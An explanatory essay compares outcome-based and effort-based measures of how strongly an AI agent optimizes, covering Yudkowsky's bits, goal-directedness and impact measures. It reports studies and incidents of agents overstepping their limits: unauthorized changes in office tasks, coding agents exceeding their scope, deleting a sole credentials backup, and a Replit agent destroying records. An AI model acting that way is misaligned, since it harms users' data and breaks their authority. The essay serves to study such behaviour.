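# Measuring how strongly an AI agent optimizes: by its outcomes or by its effort

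## What it means to measure how strongly an agent optimizes

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model connected to tools, that works toward a goal in steps: it sends an email, edits a file or runs some code, reads the result, and picks its next step. Optimizing here means moving the world into a state that ranks higher on some ordering from worse to better. Things that aren't agents can optimize too. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives two examples: a space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater, and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. Both end up somewhere they would rarely reach by chance, but the rocket reaches a much less likely place and needs engines, sensors and computers to get there.

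*Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a number for how strongly a system optimizes. The number depends only on the result, and measures how small a target the system hit among all possible outcomes. Engineers who run agents instead record what each run used in model calls, minutes, dollars and tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). The two kinds of measure often give conflicting results for the same run.

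### The parts of a measure

Any such measure starts from an agent and its environment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the standard reinforcement learning setup, in which the agent observes the state of the environment and draws an action from its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The policy depends on the language model and also on the prompt, which can include standing instructions, stored memories and the model's own written reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses a broader definition, in which evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The same model in two different harnesses therefore counts as two agents, which may well get different scores.

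The trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. The outcome is the state of the world, or of the part the evaluator watches, at the moment of judging. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with the statement that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Effort is how much the agent does or uses during the run, measured in candidates tried, compute, tokens, steps or money. An evaluator can read most of it from the trajectory, and Anthropic's sample test files log turns, tool calls and tokens alongside the checks for success. But the trajectory also includes much more than effort, such as which files the agent opened and how it explained itself.

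A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better each one is. For the rocket, Altair puts every state with the samples safely on Earth at the top and treats all other states as equally bad. The system doesn't have to represent this ranking internally. Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because a crater has no preferences. The evaluator supplies the ranking, so the same run can score well on the user's ordering and badly on the ordering of the company that owns the server.

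The last part is the baseline, which the evaluator compares with the outcome to judge how unusual the outcome is. It is often a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the agent's optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows this distribution to describe either what would happen if the agent did not act or what would happen if it took some default action. These are quite different for an agent that normally runs a nightly backup, since the backup would happen only in the second case. The baseline also depends on what the observer knows. Someone with a map of the crater expects the probe to end up at the bottom, while someone who sees only a fog-covered planet does not, so the probe's final position surprises only the second observer.

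### Why people want such a number

One use of such a measure is to compare agents. Success rates do this poorly on very hard tasks, because two systems that fail nearly every time look alike even if one comes much closer. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose fixing the task and the budget and counting how many bits of hint a system still needs to reproduce a target, such as a particular chess move or a protein sequence with the right function. A stronger system needs fewer bits. The same count also measures what each component contributes. The contribution of a search tool, for example, is how many fewer bits the system needs with it. Qin and Zhang present their five small experiments as exploratory evidence about the method, not as a ranking of deployed agents.

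Another use is to limit an agent. A sample customer-support test from Anthropic caps effort by failing any run that takes more than ten turns, and caps results by failing any run that processes a refund above $100. Researchers have also proposed impact measures, which quantify how much an agent changes the world in any direction so that designers can penalize large changes.

People also want to know when an agent does more than it was asked to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and scored whether the agent met the user's goal separately from whether it made changes the user had not authorized. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these changes came from 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous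 requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any change counted as unauthorized. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which a test that checks only for the requested result would miss.

Coding agents do this too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, paired versions of harmless tasks. The agent never exceeded its permitted scope when the prompt spelled it out, but did so in 17.1% of runs when they deleted only that passage. Evaluators who want to catch this have to read trajectories. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has analyzed almost 6,400 of them to learn what average pass rates leave out.

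### A four-digit lock

For example, an agent's task might be to open a lock with 10,000 possible codes, from 0000 to 9999. The preference ordering has two ranks, open above closed. The baseline is a single random guess, which opens the lock one time in 10,000.

The literature expresses that improbability in bits. Each bit is one halving of probability, so getting heads on a fair coin flip is one bit, and getting three heads in a row, a one in eight chance, is three bits. A one in 10,000 chance is about 13.3 bits, because narrowing 10,000 codes to one takes slightly more than thirteen halvings. The bits of independent events add, so opening two independent locks with random guesses, a one in a hundred million chance, is about 26.6 bits.

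Yudkowsky measures optimization power as the probability of doing at least as well as the agent by default, converted to bits. When outcomes have more than two ranks, it matters that this probability includes outcomes better than the agent's. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, where the agent reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is one in four and the score is two bits.

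Suppose the code is 7291 and two agents open the lock. One counts upward from 0000 and succeeds on its 7,292nd try. The other finds a note with the code on it and enters the right digits on its first try. Both achieve the same outcome, which scores 13.3 bits against the random guess, but their efforts differ by 7,291 tries. Counting upward takes many tries for most other codes too, about 5,000 on average when every code is equally likely.

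A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* made a similar point. A village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about things that Einstein cannot, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

The same 13.3 bits can take very different amounts of work. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson point out in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, a study of how people choose bank PINs, that entropy, the average number of bits in an unknown value, corresponds to yes-or-no questions about whole sets of codes. If a lock answered questions such as "is the code below 5000?", fourteen of them would always be enough. Real locks answer about one code at a time, so finding the code can take thousands of tries. If the lock also limits the tries, an agent may never find the code. Bank cards commonly lock after three wrong guesses, and at that limit the agent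 that counts upward would find a randomly chosen code three times in 10,000, while the agent with the note would be unaffected.

The score also depends on the baseline. Bonneau and colleagues collected 1.8 million four-digit sequences from the leaked passwords of a gaming website. The sequence 1234 made up 3.7% of them, and the rarest, 8439, appeared ten times. If the baseline is a guess drawn from these frequencies instead of a uniform random guess, opening a lock set to 1234 scores only 4.7 bits and opening one set to 8439 scores 17.4, even though the lock ends up open in both cases.

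Both figures leave out some facts about a run. If the note was in a colleague's locked drawer, the building's owner would want to know that first. That fact appears in the trajectory, but not in the 13.3 bits or the count of one try.

### Two senses of an extreme outcome

People who worry about strong optimization often say that it leads to extreme outcomes. "Extreme" can mean that an outcome ranks higher in a preference ordering than nearly all of the default possibilities, which is a measure of optimization. It can also mean that the outcome is far from the baseline in any direction, which is a measure of impact.

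An agent can have an enormous impact while scoring low on optimization. Another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The default chance of this is about one half, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. It would get the same score by turning the coin over by hand as by vaporizing the coin and then enclosing the sun in solar collectors to power an endless search for evidence that the coin was really gone.

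One common measure of distance from a baseline is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives, in bits, how far one probability distribution departs from another. The calculation divides each outcome's probability under the agent by its baseline probability and takes the base-two logarithm of the ratio. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by how often the agent produces it. For example, suppose the baseline is a fair coin and an agent makes it land heads 90% of the time. Heads contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5), which is 0.76, and tails contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5), which is −0.23, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

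An agent that makes the coin land *tails* 90% of the time has the same divergence, 0.53 bits. But for someone who prefers heads, heads scores one bit and tails scores zero, so the agent that favors heads averages 0.9 bits a toss and the one that favors tails averages 0.1. Divergence doesn't depend on a preference ordering, so it suits the question of impact. It also requires more data, because an evaluator can score a single run's outcome in bits but needs many runs, or a good model of the agent, to estimate the probabilities used to calculate divergence.

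A test case from Qu and colleagues shows both senses in ordinary work. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old backup that holds the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the backup as well as the trash. If we rank outcomes only by whether the trash is gone, the cautious and destructive runs tie at the top, but the destructive run ends much further from the original folder. A divergence computed over just two outcomes, trash gone and trash still there, is the same for both kinds of agent, so an evaluator will see the difference only if the list of outcomes includes the backup file.

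Large impact can also come with almost no optimization. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. The user would have preferred nearly any other outcome, so the default probability of doing at least as well was close to one and the score in bits was close to zero. A large change can also be welcome. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that penalizing all deviation alike discourages useful side effects along with harmful ones. An impact measure needs both a point of comparison and a way to measure distance from it, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that these are separate choices.

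### Three positions

An outcome-based measure of optimization depends on how unlikely the result was under the baseline, however the agent achieved it, so the two agents at the lock both score 13.3 bits. An effort-based measure depends on how many resources the agent used or how many options it searched, so the agent that counted up to 7291 optimized thousands of times harder than the one that read the note. A combined measure divides the outcome score by the effort, which gives 13.3 bits per try for the agent that read the note and about 0.002 for the other.

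## The case for judging by outcomes

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure uses only a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, and nothing about the agent itself. Later outcome measures mostly use no information about the agent either, but change other parts of the measure.

### From counting outcomes to scoring actions

The simplest version replaces default probabilities with a count. The evaluator divides the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached by the total number of outcomes, then converts the fraction to bits by taking its negative base-2 logarithm. For example, a delivery agent with ten stops has 3,628,800 possible routes. If 100 of them are at least as short as the one it picks, the fraction is one in 36,288, or 15.1 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are extremely rare. Yudkowsky points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that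 someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play.

The trouble with counting is that the score depends on how finely the evaluator divides up the outcomes. Suppose a parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. Arriving on time is the best of three outcomes and scores 1.6 bits. If the evaluator splits "late" into ten lengths of delay, arriving on time becomes the best of twelve and scores 3.6 bits. Counting also doesn't work when outcomes form a continuum, as arrival times do.

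A default distribution solves both problems. Yudkowsky already allowed a probability measure in place of a count, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the default distribution in every case, including those where counting would work. If four parcels in five arrive on time without the agent, an on-time parcel scores 0.32 bits however many kinds of lateness there are. (Where those default probabilities come from is a hard question, and impact-measure research has studied it at length.)

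The last step is to score actions rather than outcomes. An action can lead to several outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages their scores, weighting each outcome by its probability given the action. An agent that opens the four-digit lock nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 13.3, or 12.0 bits.

For plans, Yudkowsky suggested a different method from this average. It starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The evaluator ranks every possible plan by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers, and works out how rare a plan this good would be. This requires a probability measure over all possible plans, which is usually harder to obtain than one over outcomes.

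### Why leave the agent out

One reason to leave the agent out is that the measure then applies to anything that optimizes, including natural selection. A commenter under the essay objected that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both end at an equally rare point. Yudkowsky replied that ease depends on who is searching. Designs that are close together in an engineer's mind are not the ones a single DNA mutation apart, and one searcher may need only a short program to solve a problem that another can't. A measure that included difficulty would therefore need a reference searcher to compare anything. Those who would rather judge by effort consider the neglect of difficulty to be the outcome measure's main defect.

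The measure also ignores any effect that the ranking ignores. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed and is equally likely to be in either setting. Forcing it to the right setting scores one bit. By the laws of physics, this must release at least as much disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat, but the ranking ignores where the photon went. Leaving out such effects makes the score usable, because every action has countless side effects that don't matter. It also means that a ranking that left out the backup file could not distinguish the cautious coding agent from the destructive one.

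The score also measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, and Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers. In the lock example, suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that someone set out to open the lock. Someone trying to open it would succeed nine times in ten, and a random guess would succeed once in 10,000. Finding the lock open is 9,000 times likelier if someone set out to open it, so the odds become 9 to 1.

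A commenter objected that this works only in special cases. The score uses the probability of doing *at least* as well by chance, which statisticians call a tail probability, whereas Bayes' rule needs the probability of exactly what happened under each hypothesis. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it makes no difference in the lock example, where the best rank contains only one outcome. With finer rankings, the score measures how unlikely chance is to do that well, and the observer still has to estimate how likely an optimizer would be to produce that exact result.

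Another dispute concerns what the observer knows. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that someone who fully understands an optimizer will not be surprised by anything it does, so to a perfectly informed observer nothing would be an optimizer. Altair replied that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimizer. He added that the number measures how much optimization there is, as length measures how much of an object there is, and does not define optimization. That answers the objection as stated, but the evaluator still has to work out what the world would look like without the optimizer, and fully understanding the optimizer is not enough to do that.

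An outcome measure is most useful when an agent's steps are unpredictable but the result is not. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. An amateur would guess the same next move for either player. Their belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability they give to final positions in which he has won. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which turns a friend will take while driving to the airport, but can predict that they will get there, wherever they start. Evaluators of coding agents often can't guess which files the agent will open either, but they can say with some confidence whether the tests will pass.

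One commenter asked whether gravity was intelligent by that reasoning, since a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole. Others answered that someone who knew the odds at each bumper could work out where the ball ends up without mentioning any goal. Another commenter noted that a thermostat holds a room at 20°C even though nobody can predict when the heating will come on. We understand how thermostats work, so an unpredictable path to a predictable end doesn't show that anything is thinking. It does suggest that something is correcting for disturbances, which is useful to know when the goal is unknown.

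### Working out what an agent wants

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows how the agent ranks outcomes. If the agent may be pursuing something its user never asked for, the evaluator has to infer the ranking, and can easily infer one the agent doesn't have. For example, any particular string of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so someone who sees one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string and credit the mind with 30 bits of optimization.

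Yudkowsky's answer in *Measuring Optimization Power* draws on the minimum message length principle, under which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Claiming that a coin wanted the exact sequence of its thirty flips saves nothing, because naming that sequence takes the same 30 bits as listing the flips. If the coin had landed heads thirty times, "it wants heads" would be a short description that saves nearly all of those bits. But "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't attribute a mind to the coin. Describing a system as having goals is justified only when people can disturb it enough to make its steps hard to predict while its end remains easy to predict.

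The evaluator therefore uses some of the evidence to infer the agent's ranking of outcomes and some to infer how powerful the agent is, then uses both to predict what happens next. The gain in prediction has to exceed the complexity added by assuming a mind with unknown preferences. For example, suppose an agent gets many unrelated tasks, and every run ends with a copy of its notes in the same shared folder, sent by email in one run and copied by a script in another. If it takes 10 bits to specify this goal and a run would otherwise end that way one time in a hundred, each run saves about 6.6 bits, so two runs save more than the 10 bits. If the harness copies the notes automatically, that is a simpler explanation than a goal.

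MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts with a candidate utility function. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes only that level of competence. They find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actual choices, and subtract from its accuracy that of a policy that chooses uniformly at random.

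MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1.

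The average form of Yudkowsky's measure scores the same mice differently from the 2024 measure. Reaching the cheese scores one bit when the baseline is a random mouse, so the 80% mouse averages 0.8 bits and a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5. The random mouse scores zero on the 2024 measure. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores zero on Yudkowsky's measure but a full bit on the 2024 measure, because perfect avoidance is as hard to explain by chance as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this for anyone who considers it a problem.

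When the utility function is unknown, they search a whole class of functions, such as everything a small neural network can represent, and keep the highest score. The search can miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound. They tested both versions on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, wind that sometimes pushes the agent off course, and a goal square. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell even though the agent still acted optimally, because more policies now did well by accident. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal explained better than the real one did. An evaluator using this method on a real agent could therefore infer a goal that is too specific.

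They also prove that if an agent's choices can affect a final target only through some intermediate variables, the agent looks at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the target. Evaluators can therefore see evidence of a long-term goal before the far future arrives, though they may mistake an intermediate step for the agent's final goal.

A version of the coin-flip problem remains. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, a deterministic agent is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model against its own text would reveal little. The score may also be misleadingly low if evaluators leave out the variable an agent is optimizing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of a goal, but not a low score as evidence of its absence. Their method also requires running other policies in the same environment, and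 their experiments are small. They expect that looking inside the network could help in the long run. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does some of this by combining probes of the model's internal representations with behavioral tests in which the environment changes or contains several goals.

### Where the average goes wrong

The average form of Yudkowsky's measure has faults even when the goal and the default distribution are both known. Take three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, equally likely by default. The worst scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58. An action that guarantees the middle outcome therefore scores 0.58. An even gamble between the best and the worst averages 0.79, although its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the safe action. Doing nothing, which leaves the default distribution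 in place, averages 0.72, so it also scores higher than the safe action despite having lower expected utility.

The scores can also jump. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 to 3.999, the scores stay the same. When it reaches 4, it ties with the best outcome, whose score drops from 1.58 to 0.58.

All of this follows from Yudkowsky's measure using only the ranking of outcomes, which doesn't reflect that 3 is nearly as good as 4 and much better than 0. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tries replacing the default probability of doing at least as well with a share of default utility. This is the fraction of the default's average utility above the worst outcome that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The best outcome in the example now scores 0.81 bits and the middle one scores zero, so the gamble still beats the safe action.

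The new version also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 changes the two scores to 1.58 and 0.58. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the idea because of this sensitivity. It says the effect can make scores arbitrarily low, but under this formula they move back toward Yudkowsky's.

John Wentworth translates utility into description length. He assigns each outcome a probability proportional to two raised to the power of its utility, and shows that an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe outcomes in a code based on those probabilities. The difference between utilities of 3 and 4 is then one bit. But utility functions have no natural scale. Someone who assigns three outcomes utilities of 0, 6 and 8 would make the same choices as someone who assigns them 0, 3 and 4, but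 by this measure would be optimizing twice as hard. Altair had a related problem when he tried to define optimization by how fast utility changes.

### Six requirements

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* ends with a wish for a measure that uses utilities without depending on their arbitrary scale or on strange facts about the worst outcome. Written out formally, the wish becomes six requirements for a score that takes in a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function:

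1. Small changes in any of the three produce small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility than another scores higher.
6. The score of a random mixture of two actions is the same mixture of their scores.

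Each sounds reasonable, but only rescaled versions of expected utility satisfy all six. The sixth requirement means that every outcome has a score and an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. The fifth means that these averages rank actions in the same order as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory, implies that if the two rank all gambles in the same order, each outcome's score must be its utility times a positive number, plus a constant. The fourth requirement sets the constant so that the default's average score is zero, which leaves only the positive number to choose.

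In the example, we could divide each action's gain in expected utility over the default by the gap between the best and worst utilities, which is 4. The default's expected utility is 2.33, so the safe action scores (3 − 2.33) / 4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. These scores rank the two actions correctly, but they add no information beyond the utilities. A scaling factor that depended on the default and the utilities in some subtle way might still produce something useful, so the result is a strong reason to doubt that the search will succeed, but not a complete proof that it can't.

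Yudkowsky's averaged measure satisfies the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the other three. Its defenders can reply that the fourth and fifth assume the point in dispute. A person who wants money might take a dull job or pull off a perfect robbery that pays less, and it is odd to insist that the robbery involved less optimization. But we may want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. The requirements therefore suit the question of how well an agent served a goal much better than the question of how unlikely a feat it performed.

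### The least disturbance that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His measure uses a notion of disturbance that doesn't depend on goals, such as the divergence between the default distribution and another one. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's. An agent that makes a large change to get a result that a small change would have produced is scored only on the small change.

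Suppose an agent raises the chance of success from 1% to 90%. With only two outcomes, the smallest change from the default that does this well is the one the agent made, so the score is the divergence between the default distribution and the agent's. Garrabrant's formula puts the default first, so it weights each outcome by its default probability. Failure contributes 0.99 × log₂(0.99 / 0.10), which is 3.27, and success contributes 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.90), which is −0.06. The total is about 3.2 bits. On Yudkowsky's averaged measure, success counts for 6.6 bits and the agent achieves it 90% of the time, which gives about 6.0 bits.

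The score depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. If we weight by the agent's probabilities instead, the divergence is 5.5 bits, and an agent that never fails scores 6.6. In Garrabrant's order, an agent that fails 1% of the time scores 6.5 bits, one that fails 0.1% of the time scores 9.8, and one that never fails scores infinity. Removing rare failures therefore raises the score much more than it does under Yudkowsky's measure. That may suit someone who values reliability, but no finite set of test runs can show that an agent never fails.

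When an action makes things worse, the extended version of the measure subtracts the least disturbance that would bring expected utility back to its default level. For example, lowering the chance of success from 90% to 1% scores −3.2 bits. The table applies the measures to the three-outcome example.

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky, averaged (bits) | Rescaled expected utility | Garrabrant (bits) |
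|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility 3 for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Even gamble, 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Utility 4 for certain | 4 | 1.58 | 0.42 | infinite |

The safe action scores only 0.14 because a small change to the default's probabilities is enough to reach an expected utility of 3. The changed probabilities are one in six for the worst outcome, one in three for the middle and one in two for the best.

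Garrabrant's measure loses the ability to score individual outcomes. Like any divergence, it is computed from the whole distribution of results, and for an action that happens once, such as a single large trade, there may be nothing to estimate that distribution from.

### Rankings without utilities

Altair instead dropped utilities altogether. His *introduction to optimization* defines optimization as movement up a preference ordering, and *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, takes the same approach. The ordering only has to be able to compare any two states, and to place A below C whenever A is below B and B is below C.

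Altair's reason is that optimization doesn't require agency, as his example of the probe in the crater shows. An agent is a special case that needs utilities because it has to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent at C can take either a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose, it needs a number for how much better E is than D. Natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeated small adjustments, never have to make such a choice.

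On this view the faults in the last three sections matter less, since they arise from averaging over random results. A state's score, in bits, still measures how far up the ranking it is. *Draft* also compares scores along a trajectory. Altair's companion *Draft* on an "optimization toolbox" adds a comparison with what would have happened anyway, because some systems drift up the ranking by themselves. If a system starts in the top half of the ranking and ends in the top eighth, it has gained two bits. If it would have reached the top quarter without the agent, the agent contributed one of those bits.

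One objection is that real agents produce random results. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best the other half, while another reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. A ranking alone doesn't determine which of them optimizes more. Converting ranks to bits gives an answer, but it depends on how likely each state is by default. If there are eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If the default probabilities are instead 0.5% for each of the top two states, 49% for the third-best and 50% for the fourth-best, the first averages 4.3 bits and the second 6.6. Averaging bits this way treats them like any other numerical reward an agent might maximize, so the measure no longer relies on ranking alone.

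The evaluator also has to decide when to measure the outcome. If a task has a clear end, the evaluator can score the final state, but an agent that runs indefinitely has no final state. An evaluator that can only rank states can't average them over time, and has to use something like the best, worst or median state. Using the best state rewards an agent that does well once and then lets everything decay, while using the worst rewards one that prevents decline but achieves little. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the last would disqualify an agent that takes a database offline for an hour to repair it. One reply is that only the latest state matters, since anything valuable about the past should leave a trace in the present, but the evaluator still has to choose which moment counts as the latest.

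Altair concedes a more basic problem in a comment on his *draft introduction to optimization*. One can always declare whatever path a system followed to be the ranking, and every system then optimizes perfectly. His framework measures how much a system optimizes for a given ranking, but it needs something like Yudkowsky's bookkeeping to determine which rankings are worth considering.

### Playing against a random agent

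*A universal score for optimizers* adapts the same arithmetic to games. The aim is a scale on which one could say that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, is better at Go than the older program Deep Blue was at chess. The C-score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a bot picking its actions at random does at least as well as the agent. Moving from the top 10% of actions to the top 1% adds about 3.3 bits, as does moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

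An evaluator can estimate the C-score by letting the random bot play. If the bot fails to match the agent in 3,000 tries, its chance of doing so is probably below one in 1,000, and the agent's score is probably at least 10 bits. This doesn't work for a good chess player, because a random bot would essentially never match it. The suggested remedy is to use a stronger player to steer the sampling toward good moves and then correct for the steering, so the evaluator needs a system at least as good as the one under test.

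The comments raise two objections that apply to counting in general. One is that merging several similar actions into one changes the score. The other is that the score ignores the size of differences in utility, so an agent that settles for 0.9 when it could have had 1 gets the same score as one that settles for 0.1, if the only other option in both cases was 0. The author replied that in a deterministic game the two are equally good optimizers, since any numbers in the same order describe the same preferences. A commenter answered that agents usually choose without knowing their payoffs exactly, and that mistaking 0.9 for the best option takes a much smaller error than mistaking 0.1 for it.

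The author worried most about repetition. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that much utility. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices do at least as well, so it scores 1.7 bits. If the game runs twice and the agent picks 8 both times, 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to at least 16, so it scores 2.7 bits. After ten rounds of picking 8, it scores 8.5 bits. The score keeps climbing even though the agent only repeats one fairly good choice. The same would happen with an agent that runs for weeks and applies one adequate fix to thousands of files.

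Yudkowsky touched on this in *Measuring Optimization Power*. People who see an obvious program that solves many problems will be no more impressed by all the solutions than by the writing of the program. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, even though the program had to find its moves afresh in every game. A commenter on the C-score proposed a similar fix, which is to compare the agent with a randomly chosen *program* instead of random actions. One such program always picks 9 and beats the agent however long the game lasts. If that program takes 50 bits to write, a random program has at least a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of being it, so the agent can never score more than 50 bits. The ceiling depends on the programming language, however, and a language with a short command for repeating a move would lower it.

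## The case for judging by effort

None of these outcome scores depends on how much effort an agent uses to reach a result. Critics object to this, and some would rather measure the effort itself.

### What an evaluator can count

The most direct way to measure effort is to count the candidates an agent examines before it chooses one. At the four-digit lock, each code it enters is a candidate. This suits programs that list and test options, such as chess engines. But a language model often writes down one plan without listing any others, and any comparing it did inside the network leaves no candidates to count. Candidates also differ in how long they take to test, from a second for a lock code to perhaps a week for a chip design.

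Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, also includes the work inside the network. But it doesn't distinguish planning from rereading a long log file, and it leaves out training if the count starts with the run. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't see how much compute the model used.

Token counts are available because providers bill by them. However, a large model uses far more compute per token than a small one, so token counts are a poor way to compare the effort of different models. Steps are easy to count but vary even more. One step may open a file, and the next may start a script that tries the 10,000 codes of a four-digit lock in order from 0000. If the code is 7291, the script opens the lock after 7,292 tries, but the agent has used only one step and perhaps a hundred tokens.

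Measuring effort in money puts everything in one unit, including fees for paid tools. But the figure changes whenever prices do, and it leaves out whatever the agent gets for free or at someone else's expense. Elapsed time leaves out work that happens in parallel. If a thousand copies of an agent run at once and each tries ten different codes, they make 10,000 tries in the time one copy takes to make ten.

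### Advantages of a meter

With only a token counter, an evaluator can check an agent's token use at any moment, set a limit before the run starts, and stop the run when the count reaches the limit. An outcome score requires a ranking of outcomes, a baseline and a result, and the evaluator may have none of these during the run.

Judging by effort doesn't require the evaluator to know the agent's goal. If an agent has used two million tokens to tidy a folder of five files, someone should look at its trajectory, even if nobody can guess why it used so many. Limits on effort also cover outcomes that nobody foresaw. In Anthropic's customer-support test, the $100 cap on refunds works only because the evaluator thought of refunds, while the ten-turn cap applies to anything the agent might do. For an agent that guesses blindly, a cap on effort also caps results, since ten tries have at most a one-in-a-thousand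 chance of opening the lock.

Judging that two million tokens is a lot requires a baseline, though counting them doesn't. That baseline is fairly easy to get from the logs of earlier runs, which show how many tokens similar tasks usually take. Predicting what the world would look like without the agent is much harder.

### Equal scores for unequal work

When Yudkowsky (2008) set out his outcome measure in *Optimization*, several readers of his blog objected that it ignored effort. Tim Tyler wrote that if the measure takes no account of evaluations, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. An agent that tries every code on the lock always succeeds and scores 13.3 bits, and no cleverer agent can score higher.

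Shane Legg, who had worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence, argued that the size of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to reach if it sits at the top of a smooth hill, where every step upward leads toward it. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead the wrong way.

Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave an example of an easy space, where the task is to find the point closest to zero. On a line of 1,001 evenly spaced points centered on zero, reaching the best point scores 10.0 bits. In ten dimensions, with 1,001 positions along each, it scores 99.7 bits, but the solution is still to set every coordinate to zero.

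A commenter in *how to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, compared two problems that an agent could be equally likely to solve by luck. One asks what to add to a given number to get another. The other asks which true or false values for the variables in a logical formula make the formula true. Suppose exactly one answer in 2¹⁰⁰ is right for each problem, so that each solution scores 100 bits. The addition problem takes one subtraction. Nobody knows a method that solves every logical formula quickly, and a billion computers testing a billion answers a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. The commenter concluded that a definition that rates a desktop calculator as highly as a machine that could solve all such formulas isn't very useful.

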